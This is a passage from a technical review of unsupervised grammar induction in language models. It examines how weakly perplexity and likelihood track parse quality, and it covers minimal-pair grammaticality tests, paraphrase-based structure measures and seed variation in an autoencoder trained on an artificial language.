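| Left-branching | 8.9 | 116.5 |
| Right-branching | 39.7 | 116.1 |
| Random | 34.9 | 113.5 |
| Rank-PCFG | 65.3 | 113.4 |
| StructFormer | 58.9 | 112.0 |
| DIORA | 50.0 | 111.6 |
| NBL-PCFG | 64.7 | 111.5 |

Guidance from random trees and from Rank-PCFG's trees leads to practically the same likelihood, although their F1 differs by 30 points. Left- and right-branching trees are about 31 points apart in F1, but their likelihoods differ by less than the variation between runs. Likelihood is therefore far too coarse to rank the sources of trees. It does reflect structure somewhat, since the two rigid branching patterns fit the text worst and the three best fits all have an F1 of at least 50.

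Guidance also made the runs agree much more closely, even when the guiding trees were poor. The standard deviation of F1 was at most 1.4 for every source in the table. Some of this agreement arises because all runs with a given source used the same trees. For the redesigned grammar in Park and Kim's 2025 paper, the standard deviation also fell, from 5.2 with training on likelihood alone to 0.3 with guidance from the trees of three older parsers.

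Likelihood may favour the wrong trees. A tree can be probable because it reuses a few very probable rules. Park and Kim call this a simplicity bias and expect it to produce repetitive left- or right-branching trees. In the trees from Rank-PCFG with five phrase symbols, the three most frequent rules accounted for 46.1% of all rule uses, compared with 38.7% for a guided grammar of the same size.

Starting from a good grammar does not solve the problem. Kim, Dyer and Rush describe a 2007 finding that when simple PCFGs are trained first on annotated trees and then on sentences alone, the likelihood improves while the grammar moves far from the one learned from the trees. They take this as evidence that such a PCFG is a poor model of English, so the probabilities that fit the text best are not the ones that describe its phrases. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* describes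 an early experiment in which entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, improved during training on raw text while bracketing accuracy stayed around 37%.

### Predicting words without finding phrases

In the language of dogs and mice, all the uncertainty comes from the choice of words and none from the structure. In ordinary text, most of it still comes from word choice. Kim, Rush and colleagues trained the supervised version of URNNG on annotated trees, and it reached a perplexity of 88.7 on the Penn Treebank. This figure includes uncertainty about the tree. Scoring only the words, given trees from the model's own parser, lowers the perplexity only to 74.6. The tree does not determine whether the word after *the company's profit* is *rose*, *fell* or *doubled*.

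Much of that guessing depends on topic and on the last few words, which a model can use without any phrases. Kim, Dyer and Rush list perplexity and F1 for the best run of several models, all with the same text and vocabulary:

| Model | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 86.2 | – |
| PRPN | 87.1 | 47.9 |
| ON-LSTM | 87.2 | 50.0 |
| Compound PCFG | 196.3 | 60.1 |
| Neural PCFG | 252.6 | 52.6 |

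The compound PCFG has more than twice the perplexity of PRPN and ON-LSTM but produces the best trees. A PCFG generates each word using only the symbols above it in the tree (and, in the compound version, one vector for the whole sentence), so it misses many useful cues from earlier words. This limitation makes its predictions worse, but it also makes them depend on the trees.

To remove the limitation, Kim, Dyer and Rush made the compound PCFG predict each word using an LSTM that took all the previous words as input. The perplexity almost matched that of an ordinary neural language model, but F1 fell sharply to about 25. This was probably because the LSTM could now predict the words well whatever the tree was, so a better tree would have improved the training objective very little. Giving grammar B a second symbol causes the same problem on a much smaller scale.

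### Perplexity and F1 in the PRPN replication

PRPN was designed to learn syntax by predicting words, so it is well suited to testing whether the two are linked. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, a replication study, tested two configurations from the original work, PRPN-LM for language modelling and PRPN-UP for unsupervised parsing. It trained them on either the Penn Treebank's news text or AllNLI, which combines MultiNLI with another collection of sentence pairs. Training stopped when either perplexity or F1 was best on validation data.

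| Configuration | Training text | Stopped by | Vocabulary | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN-LM | News | Perplexity | 10,000 | 61.4 | 37.4 |
| PRPN-LM | News | F1 | 10,000 | 81.6 | 33.4 |
| PRPN-UP | News | Perplexity | 15,800 | 112.1 | 26.0 |
| PRPN-UP | News | F1 | 15,800 | 112.8 | 26.2 |
| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | Perplexity | 76,000 | 797.5 | 38.3 |
| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | F1 | 76,000 | 848.9 | 36.9 |

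The perplexities are medians and the F1 scores are averages over five runs, all on the Penn Treebank test section. In the same evaluation, random trees score 21.3.

PRPN-UP's perplexity is about seven times higher after training on AllNLI than after training on news, yet its F1 is 11 to 12 points higher. The perplexities are not comparable, so this does not show that the trees improved while prediction got worse. A model with a vocabulary of 76,000 words has to distinguish thousands of rare words that the other models treat as a single unknown word. Reducing PRPN-UP's vocabulary from 15,800 to 10,000 words lowered its perplexity on news from 112.1 to 92.8.

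The training text matters too. The AllNLI models had to predict newspaper sentences after training on quite different text. They also went through their training text only 15 times, compared with up to 100 times for the news models. By then their parsing had levelled off, but their perplexity was still falling. AllNLI also has far more sentences than the news corpus, which may have improved the trees. The comparison suggests that knowledge of phrases can transfer to a new kind of text better than knowledge of which words to expect, but it does not show that poor prediction leads to better trees.

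The models trained on news are easier to compare, and their results suggest the opposite, since PRPN-LM has both the lowest perplexity and the highest F1. Stopping its training by perplexity, after about 65 passes through the text, also gave better trees than stopping by F1, after about 13. This is odd, because stopping by F1 is meant to pick the point of best parsing, and the replication does not explain it. For PRPN-UP, the stopping rule made almost no difference to perplexity or F1.

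Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of better prediction, because PRPN-LM is also the larger configuration. Its word vectors are four times as long, and it has three times as many units per layer. The larger size could have improved its predictions and its trees separately.

### A measure of structure built from paraphrases

Chen, He and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing copies of the same model. They trained eight copies of each of five PCFG variants to maximize likelihood, changing only the random starting point. For each variant, they computed the rank correlation between the eight copies' likelihoods and F1 scores on every sentence in the English validation set. This correlation is 1 if likelihood and F1 put the copies in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average over all sentences was between −0.01 and 0.11, depending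 on the variant.

Each correlation is computed within a single sentence, so differences in difficulty between sentences cannot hide or create a link between likelihood and structure. But fully trained copies of one model have similar likelihoods, and small differences are bound to be noisy. The result therefore shows that likelihood cannot be used to choose between fully trained copies, but it does not show that likelihood is unrelated to structure in general.

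As an alternative, Chen and colleagues propose a measure called SemInfo, short for semantic information. Like the GPT-3.5 method described earlier, it looks for runs of words that survive rephrasing, on the idea that constituents carry units of meaning. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each sentence in response to eight different prompts that ask it to preserve the meaning. Suppose three rewrites of *the old man saw the dog* are:

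- *the dog was seen by the old man*
- *it was the old man who saw the dog*
- *did the old man see the dog*

For each rewrite, the method finds the maximal shared substrings, the runs of words that occur in both sentences and are not part of a longer shared run. These are *the old man* and *the dog* in the first and third rewrites, and *the old man* and *saw the dog* in the second. *Old man* occurs in all three rewrites but gets a count of zero because it is always part of *the old man*.

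The method then gives more weight to runs that are rare in the corpus. A run like *of the* might survive many rewrites simply because it is common, which says little about the meaning of any particular sentence. For a run s in a corpus of D sentences,

score(s) = (number of rewrites in which s is maximal) × ln(D / number of corpus sentences for which s is maximal)

Say the corpus has 1,000 sentences, and *the old man* is a maximal run for 5 of them, *the dog* for 20 and *saw the dog* for 1. Their scores are 3 × 5.3 = 15.9, 2 × 3.9 = 7.8 and 1 × 6.9 = 6.9. A tree's SemInfo is the sum over its constituents, so ((the (old man)) (saw (the dog))) gets 30.6. A tree that groups *the old man saw* instead of *saw the dog* gets 23.7. (In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also use logarithms of the counts, so that a few very frequent runs don't dominate.)

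SemInfo can also serve as a training objective. The grammar gives each span a probability of being a constituent, and the method samples trees from these probabilities. Training then makes trees with above-average SemInfo more likely and the others less likely. The objective still includes the likelihood, which makes training considerably more stable.

The table shows both uses of the measure for English. The correlations come from the copies trained on likelihood, and the F1 scores are averages over three further runs with each objective. TN-PCFG is a predecessor of Rank-PCFG, and SC-PCFG is SN-PCFG with an added vector for each sentence, as in the compound PCFG.

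| Grammar | Correlation of likelihood with F1 | Correlation of SemInfo with F1 | F1, likelihood training | F1, SemInfo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | −0.01 | 0.63 | 51.0 | 64.5 |
| Compound PCFG | 0.02 | 0.65 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| TN-PCFG | 0.11 | 0.64 | 53.4 | 66.6 |
| SN-PCFG | 0.01 | 0.93 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| SC-PCFG | −0.00 | 0.64 | 49.4 | 67.3 |

SemInfo training raised F1 by an average of 13.1 points in English, 7.3 in French, 6.0 in Chinese and 4.9 in German. The improvement was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 combinations of grammar and language. F1 fell only for the compound PCFG in Chinese, from 51.5 to 50.4.

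The grammar still helps. Choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo, without any grammar, gives an F1 of 58.3 in English, 6 to 9 points below the trained grammars. Chen and colleagues suggest that the grammar filters out noise in the paraphrases. German is an exception, where the trees chosen without a grammar score slightly higher than those from any of the trained grammars.

The neural PCFG's F1 also depends heavily on the training objective. It is 53.3 after likelihood training, about 66 after SemInfo training and up to 73.5 after training on annotated trees. The grammar can therefore represent much better trees than likelihood training finds. SemInfo finds many of them, but it uses information from a large language model, so its result does not show that the training text alone contains enough evidence to choose them.

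### When perplexity is informative about trees

Perplexity is most informative about trees when the models differ in little else and need their trees to predict words. Kim, Dyer and Rush came close to this when they trained five copies of a recurrent neural network grammar, each on trees from a different source, and then continued training each copy on sentences alone. This model generates words using vectors for the phrases it has already built, so a bad tree gives it less useful vectors.

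| Source of trees | Perplexity | F1 | Perplexity after further training | F1 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 95.3 | 47.8 | 90.1 | 51.6 |
| ON-LSTM | 95.2 | 50.6 | 89.9 | 55.1 |
| Neural PCFG | 95.8 | 51.4 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Compound PCFG | 89.8 | 58.1 | 83.7 | 66.9 |
| Treebank, binarised | 80.6 | 71.9 | 78.3 | 72.8 |

After the further training, perplexity and F1 rank the five copies in the same order. Before it, the first three perplexities are too close to rank, but the compound PCFG's trees and the treebank's trees clearly stand out on both measures. The neural PCFG has by far the worst perplexity of the four unsupervised models when it predicts words itself, but after the further training its trees give this network a better perplexity than those of PRPN or ON-LSTM. We can therefore learn something about the trees by comparing perplexities within one architecture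 that we would miss by comparing the original models.

The link is weaker in the similar experiment of Kim, Rush and colleagues, who kept punctuation and used a larger vocabulary.

| Trees | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 113.2 | 17.0 |
| Left-branching | 100.9 | 10.3 |
| Right-branching | 93.3 | 34.8 |
| URNNG's own | 90.6 | 40.7 |
| Treebank | 88.7 | 68.1 |

Perplexity separates the random and left-branching trees from the rest, although it ranks those two in the wrong order. It differs little among the remaining trees. Moving from URNNG's trees to the treebank's raises F1 by 27 points but improves perplexity by only 1.9 points. When the researchers continued training the treebank version on sentences alone, its perplexity improved further to 85.9, while its F1 fell from 68.1 to 67.7.

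Large differences in perplexity can also be a sign that training has gone wrong. In the same study, PRPN's default settings gave a perplexity of 126.2 and an F1 of 32.9. Tuning improved these to 96.7 and 41.2, and improved both measures in Chinese too. Likewise, the traditional PCFG that failed for Kim, Dyer and Rush had a much higher training perplexity than their neural PCFG. Since the two models share their assumptions, the high perplexity suggested that training had failed.

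The same reasoning explains why likelihood tracks parsing quality early in training. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by their average likelihood and F1 over the whole validation set. For the neural PCFG, the two correlated strongly at first, but the correlation fell below 0.4 late in training. Early checkpoints range from nearly untrained to reasonably good, so a higher likelihood mostly indicates that a model has learned more of everything, including some structure. Later checkpoints predict about equally well and differ mainly in which structure they have learned. This would explain how likelihood training can produce useful parsers even though likelihood is poor at identifying the best finished parser.

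*Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) reports a stronger link at the end of training than Park and Kim found. Across finished runs of a different kind of PCFG learner, likelihood and parsing accuracy had a correlation of 0.39. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in accuracy. The study describes likelihood as noisy and unreliable, and recommends it only for a preliminary choice between models.

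Perplexity can weed out failed runs, provided that the models share an architecture, a vocabulary and a test text. Choosing among the remaining runs requires some evidence about the trees themselves, but a small amount can make a large difference. ON-LSTM reached an F1 of 39.0 when researchers selected the model by perplexity and 51.5 when they selected it using just 15 annotated trees.

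## Perplexity compared with tests of grammatical judgement

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts every word of a text, and most words depend more on topic and phrasing than on grammar. A narrower test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. This test needs no treebank or tree readout, so it also works for models that don't produce trees.

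### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one controlled respect. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, give the example *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, which becomes ungrammatical if *is* replaces *are*. If a model gives *are* a probability of 1/16 and *is* a probability of 1/64 after *the keys to the cabinet*, it passes because the grammatical verb is more probable. Researchers often convert these probabilities to surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, which is 4 bits for *are* and 6 bits for *is*. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their rarity doesn't affect the comparison.

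A model that used only the previous word would probably fail, because *is* follows *cabinet* more often than *are* does. To pass, a model has to connect the verb with *keys* instead, so success suggests that the model is sensitive to structure.

Passing such a test does not reveal a tree, because a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule that involves no phrases and fails on *behind the cabinets the key is*. More varied pairs can rule out such shortcuts, but the grouping would still be uncertain. The subject *the keys to the cabinet* could be grouped as ((the keys) (to (the cabinet))) or (the (keys (to (the cabinet)))), and the verb agrees with *keys* in both. The two grammars for *dogs chase birds* described earlier would get identical scores on any set of minimal pairs, since each string has the same probability under both grammars.

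The best-known English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes it as 67,000 pairs across 67 datasets, covering word forms, syntax and meaning. A model passes a pair if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the whole ungrammatical one. A later collection, MultiBLiMP, covers 101 languages but only subject–verb agreement, which current models handle well according to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

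The tests by Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, available on the SyntaxGym platform, measure surprisal at a chosen word and often require several comparisons at once. One test uses these four sentence beginnings. The surprisals are invented for illustration.

| | Beginning | Surprisal at *found* |
|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos found | 14 |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos found | 10 |
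| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos found | 9 |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found | 8 |

People stumble over *found* in A because they have taken *kicked* as the main verb. Both *forgotten* and *who was* rule out that reading. A model passes if *found* is less surprising in B and in C than in A, and if the difference between C and D is smaller than the difference between A and B (here 1 compared with 4). The last condition avoids passing a model that simply expects *found* more after *forgotten* than after *kicked*. This test comes closer to testing constituent structure than agreement does, because the model has to treat *kicked in the chaos* as part of the subject.

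*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reviews the dispute over testing chatbots by asking them whether a sentence is grammatical. In one study, models answered with near-chance accuracy and said yes too often. Critics replied that the question also tests whether a model can follow instructions, and later work found that chat models retain grammatical knowledge that their answers don't reflect.

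### Why the two measures can disagree

Minimal-pair tests and perplexity use the same word probabilities. Perplexity averages their logarithms over a whole corpus, whereas a minimal-pair test records only which of two matched sentences is more probable.

Suppose a text of 10,000 words contains ten verbs like the one in *the keys to the cabinet are*. Model A has a perplexity of 50 and, at each of these verbs, gives the correct *are* a probability of 0.02 and *is* a probability of 0.04. Model B swaps these two probabilities and is otherwise identical. Its perplexity is 50 · exp(−0.001 · ln 2) = 49.97, but its accuracy on pairs made from these sentences is 100%, compared with 0% for Model A.

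Model C gives every word in the text a probability 10% higher than model A does, perhaps because it has learned more about the topic. Its perplexity falls to 45.5. But it gives *are* a probability of only 0.022, so if the probability of *is* stays at 0.04, model C fails all ten pairs.

### Varying the model and the amount of text

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues checked how far the two measures diverge in practice. They trained five kinds of model on four amounts of news text and ran each of the 20 combinations on 34 sets of tests, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns, sentences nested inside sentences and other constructions. Random guessing would score about 25%. These are the perplexities on a shared test text:

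| Model | 1 million tokens | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| ON-LSTM | 71.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Recurrent neural network grammar | 122.5 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 architecture | 529.9 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

The recurrent neural network grammar had a worse perplexity than the LSTM in every column but did clearly better on the syntactic tests. The researchers found no simple relation between perplexity and syntactic score among the neural models other than GPT-2, especially when comparing models trained on the same amount of text. The kind of model affected the syntactic score more than the amount of training text did.

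However, the grammar had an advantage because it was trained on trees from a supervised parser. Its result shows that supplied trees can improve syntactic judgements without producing the best perplexity, but not that a model can find such trees in raw text. Perplexities in different columns are not strictly comparable, because most of the models had larger vocabularies when they trained on more text.

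GPT-2 had a different advantage, which was that it split words into pieces using a vocabulary derived from a much larger corpus. When Hu, Gauthier and colleagues retrained it on whole words, it still reached a good perplexity, but its syntactic score fell sharply. So the choice of vocabulary can affect perplexity and syntactic score quite differently, even within one architecture.

### Holding vocabulary and size fixed

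Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, removed the difference in vocabulary by training several versions of the GPT-2 architecture on the same news text with the same word pieces. The ordinary version predicts only words. Another also predicts when each constituent opens and closes, which it learned from a parser's trees. A further version restricts two attention heads in each layer, so that one attends only to the most recently opened constituent and the other only to what lies outside it.

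| Model | SyntaxGym tests | BLiMP, 100 pairs per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 66.5% | 70.8% |
| Words and trees | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| Words and trees, restricted attention | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Released GPT-2 | 80.8% | 82.7% |

The first three models have very similar perplexities but differ by up to 8 points on the SyntaxGym tests. The perplexities of the models with trees are approximate, because Qian and colleagues used one reference tree per sentence instead of summing over all possible trees. Both measures improved with the larger training corpus, and the released GPT-2, which saw far more text but no trees, has the highest scores.

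In *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, Yoshida and Oseki (2022) also matched the models' sizes, at about 16.6 million parameters each. Some of their models merge the parts of a constituent into a single vector when it closes, which they call composition. Accuracy on the SyntaxGym tests was as follows:

| Architecture | No trees | Trees, no composition | Trees and composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.6% | 72.5% | 81.1% |
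| Transformer | 48.1% | 75.4% | 83.8% |

Supplying trees generally improved both accuracy and perplexity. Among the models with trees, the transformer without composition had better perplexity than either model with composition, but its accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower.

This experiment also shows that a model can group the words correctly and still fail a pair. One set of pairs contrasts *The shirt that the man bought ripped* with *The shirt that the man ripped bought*. Composition lowered accuracy on such nested sentences by 4.8 points for the LSTM and 1.8 for the transformer, although it slightly improved the trees. On the grammatical sentences, the trees from the models with composition had F1 scores of 96.7 and 95.2 against a supervised parser's trees. Yoshida and Oseki suggest that the single vector for *the shirt that the man bought* loses the information that a shirt is not alive.

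Models trained without parse trees show a similar pattern. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tested the MiniBERTas, 12 RoBERTa masked language models, with three trained on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They obtained left-to-right predictions by hiding the current word and everything after it. In one test, a model should give the full stop a lower probability in *Because the students did not like the material.* than in the same sentence without *because*, since the main clause is missing.

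Models trained on more text tended to have both lower perplexity and higher syntactic scores. Among models trained on the same amount, perplexity and syntactic score had no clear relation. The syntactic scores of two models trained on 100 million words differed by 15 points, and the better one beat all three models trained on 1 billion. Three models per group are too few to rule out a relation, especially as the MiniBERTas' developers had released only the runs with the lowest perplexity. But the 15-point gap shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee a good syntactic score.

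In the thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) changed the content of the training text rather than its amount, filtering out particular constructions before training LSTMs and transformers. Jumelet concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence. A model's success on a construction therefore need not come from memorised examples of it.

### Whether probabilities are too blunt

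Ungrammatical sentences are not the only surprising ones. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared 50 ordinary sentences with four altered versions of each, using eight models. *John was craving a glass of cold water* has these alternatives:

- Less frequent: *cold beer*
- Ungrammatical: *water cold*
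- Pragmatically odd: *cold tears*
- Semantically odd: *cold laptops*

All eight models found the ungrammatical sentences, such as the one with *water cold*, more surprising than the less frequent ones, but they found the semantically odd sentences more surprising still. The pragmatically odd sentences did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and were more surprising in the eighth. High surprisal was therefore not specific to bad grammar. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is too blunt a measure to be linked directly to a model's knowledge of syntax. They argue that earlier studies found a link between surprisal and ungrammaticality because their sentence pairs differed only in grammar.

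Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend minimal pairs for that very reason. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message m and on how likely the speaker is to make an error. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of errors possible at each step, then, in simplified form:

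- grammatical sentence: P(m) · (1 − ε)
- the same message with one error: P(m) · ε · (1 − ε) / K

The grammatical sentence is K/ε times as probable, whatever the message. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, that is 1,000 times. If the message has a probability of one in a million, the two sentences have probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. A grammatical sentence with a message 10,000 times rarer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, lower than the ungrammatical sentence with the common message. The grammatical sentence is more probable in every matched pair, but no single cutoff separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to *the moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *the moon emerge*, presumably because people usually talk about one moon.

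Their experiments on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs mostly support this account. The English models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.75 even after correcting for length and word frequency. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

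Earlier work by Leivada had objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative. String probabilities do differ from people in this way, but the matched pairs are still informative. A model that consistently prefers *cold water* to *water cold* has learned something about English word order, even if it gives *cold laptops* a lower probability than *water cold*. *Cold laptops* also changes the message, so Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would expect a large drop in probability. The ungrammatical sentences in the study all swap two words, and other errors might lower the probability more.

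The criticism applies more strongly to pairs that do not keep the message constant. One BLiMP dataset contrasts *Amanda was respected by some waitresses* with *Amanda was respected by some picture*. A model could pass this pair just because it has learned that pictures don't respect people, so success on it is weak evidence of syntactic knowledge.

### Whether the difference falls on the decisive word

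Even with a well-matched pair, a sentence's total probability does not show which words made the difference. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, calculated perplexity token by token for four models. If *herself* in *Katherine can't help herself* is changed to *himself*, that word should account for most of the difference. They compared the share of the difference that fell on such decisive words with the share that fell on a typical token.

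On two BLiMP datasets, one for reflexive pronouns and one for pairs like *waitresses* and *picture*, the decisive words explained at most half of the difference. In a separate task on ambiguous sentences, they sometimes explained all of it. High accuracy did not go with a high share explained by these words, so a model could choose correctly even when much of the difference came from other words.

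Prins and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on unexpected cues. They may be right, but some spread is normal in a left-to-right model, because changing one word also changes the probability of the words after it. Their setup makes spread more likely. They put both sentences of a pair in one prompt and compared a version with correct labels to one with incorrect labels, whereas a standard BLiMP test scores each sentence by itself.

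### Grammaticality in hidden states

A model's hidden states might also distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even when its probabilities don't clearly do so. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, much as Cao and colleagues did for their constituency tests. They then trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies using the hidden state at the last token. The training data included no human judgements of grammar and no trees.

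They then compared the probe with average log-probability per token, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does. CoLA contains single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The ranges cover six language models and include the 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Average log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
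| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. This addresses Leivada and colleagues' objection, because it suggests that the probe responds more to grammar and less to meaning than probability does. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47). The hidden states therefore contain information about grammaticality that a sentence's probability largely obscures. But the probe gives each sentence a single score, which does not show how the model groups the words.

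The probe does not always outperform probability. Trained only on English, it was usually better than probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences in six other languages, but probability remained better on matched Dutch pairs. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes judging single sentences against a fixed threshold generally do worse than probabilities compared within pairs. The probe's task is harder there because it has no matched sentence for comparison. But results also vary by dataset when both methods use pairs: the probe does better on some BLiMP datasets in nearly all models, and probability does better on others. In Wang and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, for instance, the probe is right on 95% of subject–verb agreement pairs and probability on 83%, but on pairs that test ellipsis (leaving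 out repeated words), the probe is right on 74% and probability on 82%.

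## Results on artificial languages whose structure is known

When a model's tree for an English sentence differs from the treebank's, it is often unclear whether the model is wrong or has found another valid analysis. An artificial language removes this doubt because the experimenter writes the grammar, and so knows every valid tree and the chance that a random tree would be valid. The experimenter then generates sentences from the grammar and trains a model on those sentences alone. Two recent studies used this method, and both found that training the same model again can produce very different trees.

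### Merging a sentence into one vector

Kemal and Lieck's autoencoder has one network, the merger, that combines neighbouring vectors until a single vector of 32 numbers represents the whole sentence. A second network, the unmerger, estimates the two original vectors from each merged one, and its squared error measures how hard that merge is to undo.

The model receives no trees, so it considers all of them in a chart. A single word scores 0, and a longer span scores

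s(span) = ln Σ exp[ s(left) + s(right) − error(left, right) ], where the sum runs over all splits

Suppose a sentence has three words. Merging the last two words first gives errors of 0.2 and 0.3, and starting with the first two gives 0.9 and 0.6. The two trees score −0.5 and −1.5, so the sentence scores ln(e^−0.5 + e^−1.5) = −0.19. Training raises this score, and each tree affects the update in proportion to its exponentiated score, here 73% and 27%, so the model also keeps learning from lower-scoring trees. The program extracts a single tree by following the best splits, as in DIORA.

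A merge that is easy to undo need not follow the grammar. The pressure towards constituents is supposed to come from the information penalty. The model represents each number in a vector as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the penalty for that number is its divergence from a standard normal distribution:

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 whatever the words are, but then the number carries no information about them. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.8. The full training objective combines this penalty with the chart score and the error in reproducing the words from the final vector. Because the objective also rewards merges that are easy to undo, finding the right trees would not by itself show that compression was responsible.

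The grammar has 19 words in six categories, such as verbs and adverbs, and produces sentences of two to eight words. Its ambiguity is roughly like that of the English phrase *really very loudly*, which can be grouped as ((really very) loudly) or (really (very loudly)). Of the 1,370 word strings in the data, 63.1% have more than one valid tree. Strings of two or three words have only one, while eight-word strings have an average of 10.8 out of 429 possible binary trees. Kemal and Lieck held out a tenth of the strings at each length for testing.

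### The same model with different random seeds

Kemal and Lieck trained 96 copies of the model, in four groups of 24, on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training examples. Parse-validity, the share of test sentences that receive a tree the grammar allows, ranged from 1% to 100%. The group medians ranged from 24% to 55%, so in the worst group a typical copy did worse than right-branching trees, which are valid for 42% of the test strings. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the baseline counts each string once, while the models' scores count an ambiguous string once for each tree that generated it in the data.)

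Changing the penalty, the vector size, the batch size or the learning rate did not remove this variation. DIORA, which also uses a chart, varies by only about half an F1 point between runs. Kemal and Lieck suspect that forcing the whole sentence through one vector causes the instability, but they have not tested this.

The copies with the best trees were also poor at the task they were trained on, which was to reproduce the sentence. Kemal and Lieck took four good parsers and continued training them from 2,500 to 15,000 steps, after resetting the learning rate to its maximum:

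| Seed | Valid trees, 2,500 steps | Sentences reproduced exactly | Valid trees, 15,000 steps | Sentences reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 90% | 9% | 86% | 65% |
| 74 | 99% | 17% | 97% | 64% |
| 93 | 100% | 6% | 33% | 85% |
| 134 | 100% | 17% | 100% | 71% |

After the longer training, the copy that reproduced the most sentences had by far the worst trees. When Kemal and Lieck instead continued training the same copy without resetting the learning rate, it reproduced 72% of the sentences and 80% of its trees were valid. Anyone choosing between these two versions by their performance on the training task would choose the worse parser, which can also happen when choosing by perplexity.

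Kemal and Lieck attribute the poor reproduction at 2,500 steps to the tight bottleneck, meaning the heavy information penalty. When they supplied the trees, raising the penalty's weight from 0.002 to 0.05 reduced exact reproduction from 95% to 86%. But 86% is still far above the 6% to 17% in the table, and loosening the penalty during the longer training did not help. Short training and the need to find trees at the same time probably matter more. Kemal and Lieck similarly argue that, in the longer runs, finding structure and reproducing words compete for the model's capacity.

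### Choosing good runs without annotated trees

A researcher with only raw text could not check which of the 96 copies had found the grammar. Kemal and Lieck assumed that good copies would produce similar trees and that bad ones would fail in different ways. They therefore calculated each copy's peer agreement, the average share of training sentences on which its tree is identical to another copy's. This measure is similar to self-F1 but stricter, because self-F1 gives credit for each shared span.

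Peer agreement had a rank correlation of 0.86 with parse-validity across the 96 copies and at least 0.84 within each group. Likelihood was almost uncorrelated with F1 across finished copies of the PCFGs discussed earlier, but the 96 copies differ far more in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Peer agreement also depends on the copies failing in different ways. If most had settled on right-branching trees, as URNNG did in all five runs of one comparison, peer agreement would have selected those copies.

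In each group, the eight copies with the highest agreement then vote on the spans of each training sentence, and a dynamic program assembles the tree whose spans have the most votes in total. Voting on spans rather than whole trees matters when a sentence is ambiguous. Suppose three copies return different valid trees that share most of their spans, and two others return the same invalid tree. The invalid tree would win a vote on whole trees, with two votes against one for each valid tree, but the spans that the valid trees share get three votes each. Across seven groups of 24 copies, including three groups trained on newly generated sentences, span voting gave valid trees for 93% of the training strings on average, compared with 87% for whole-tree voting.

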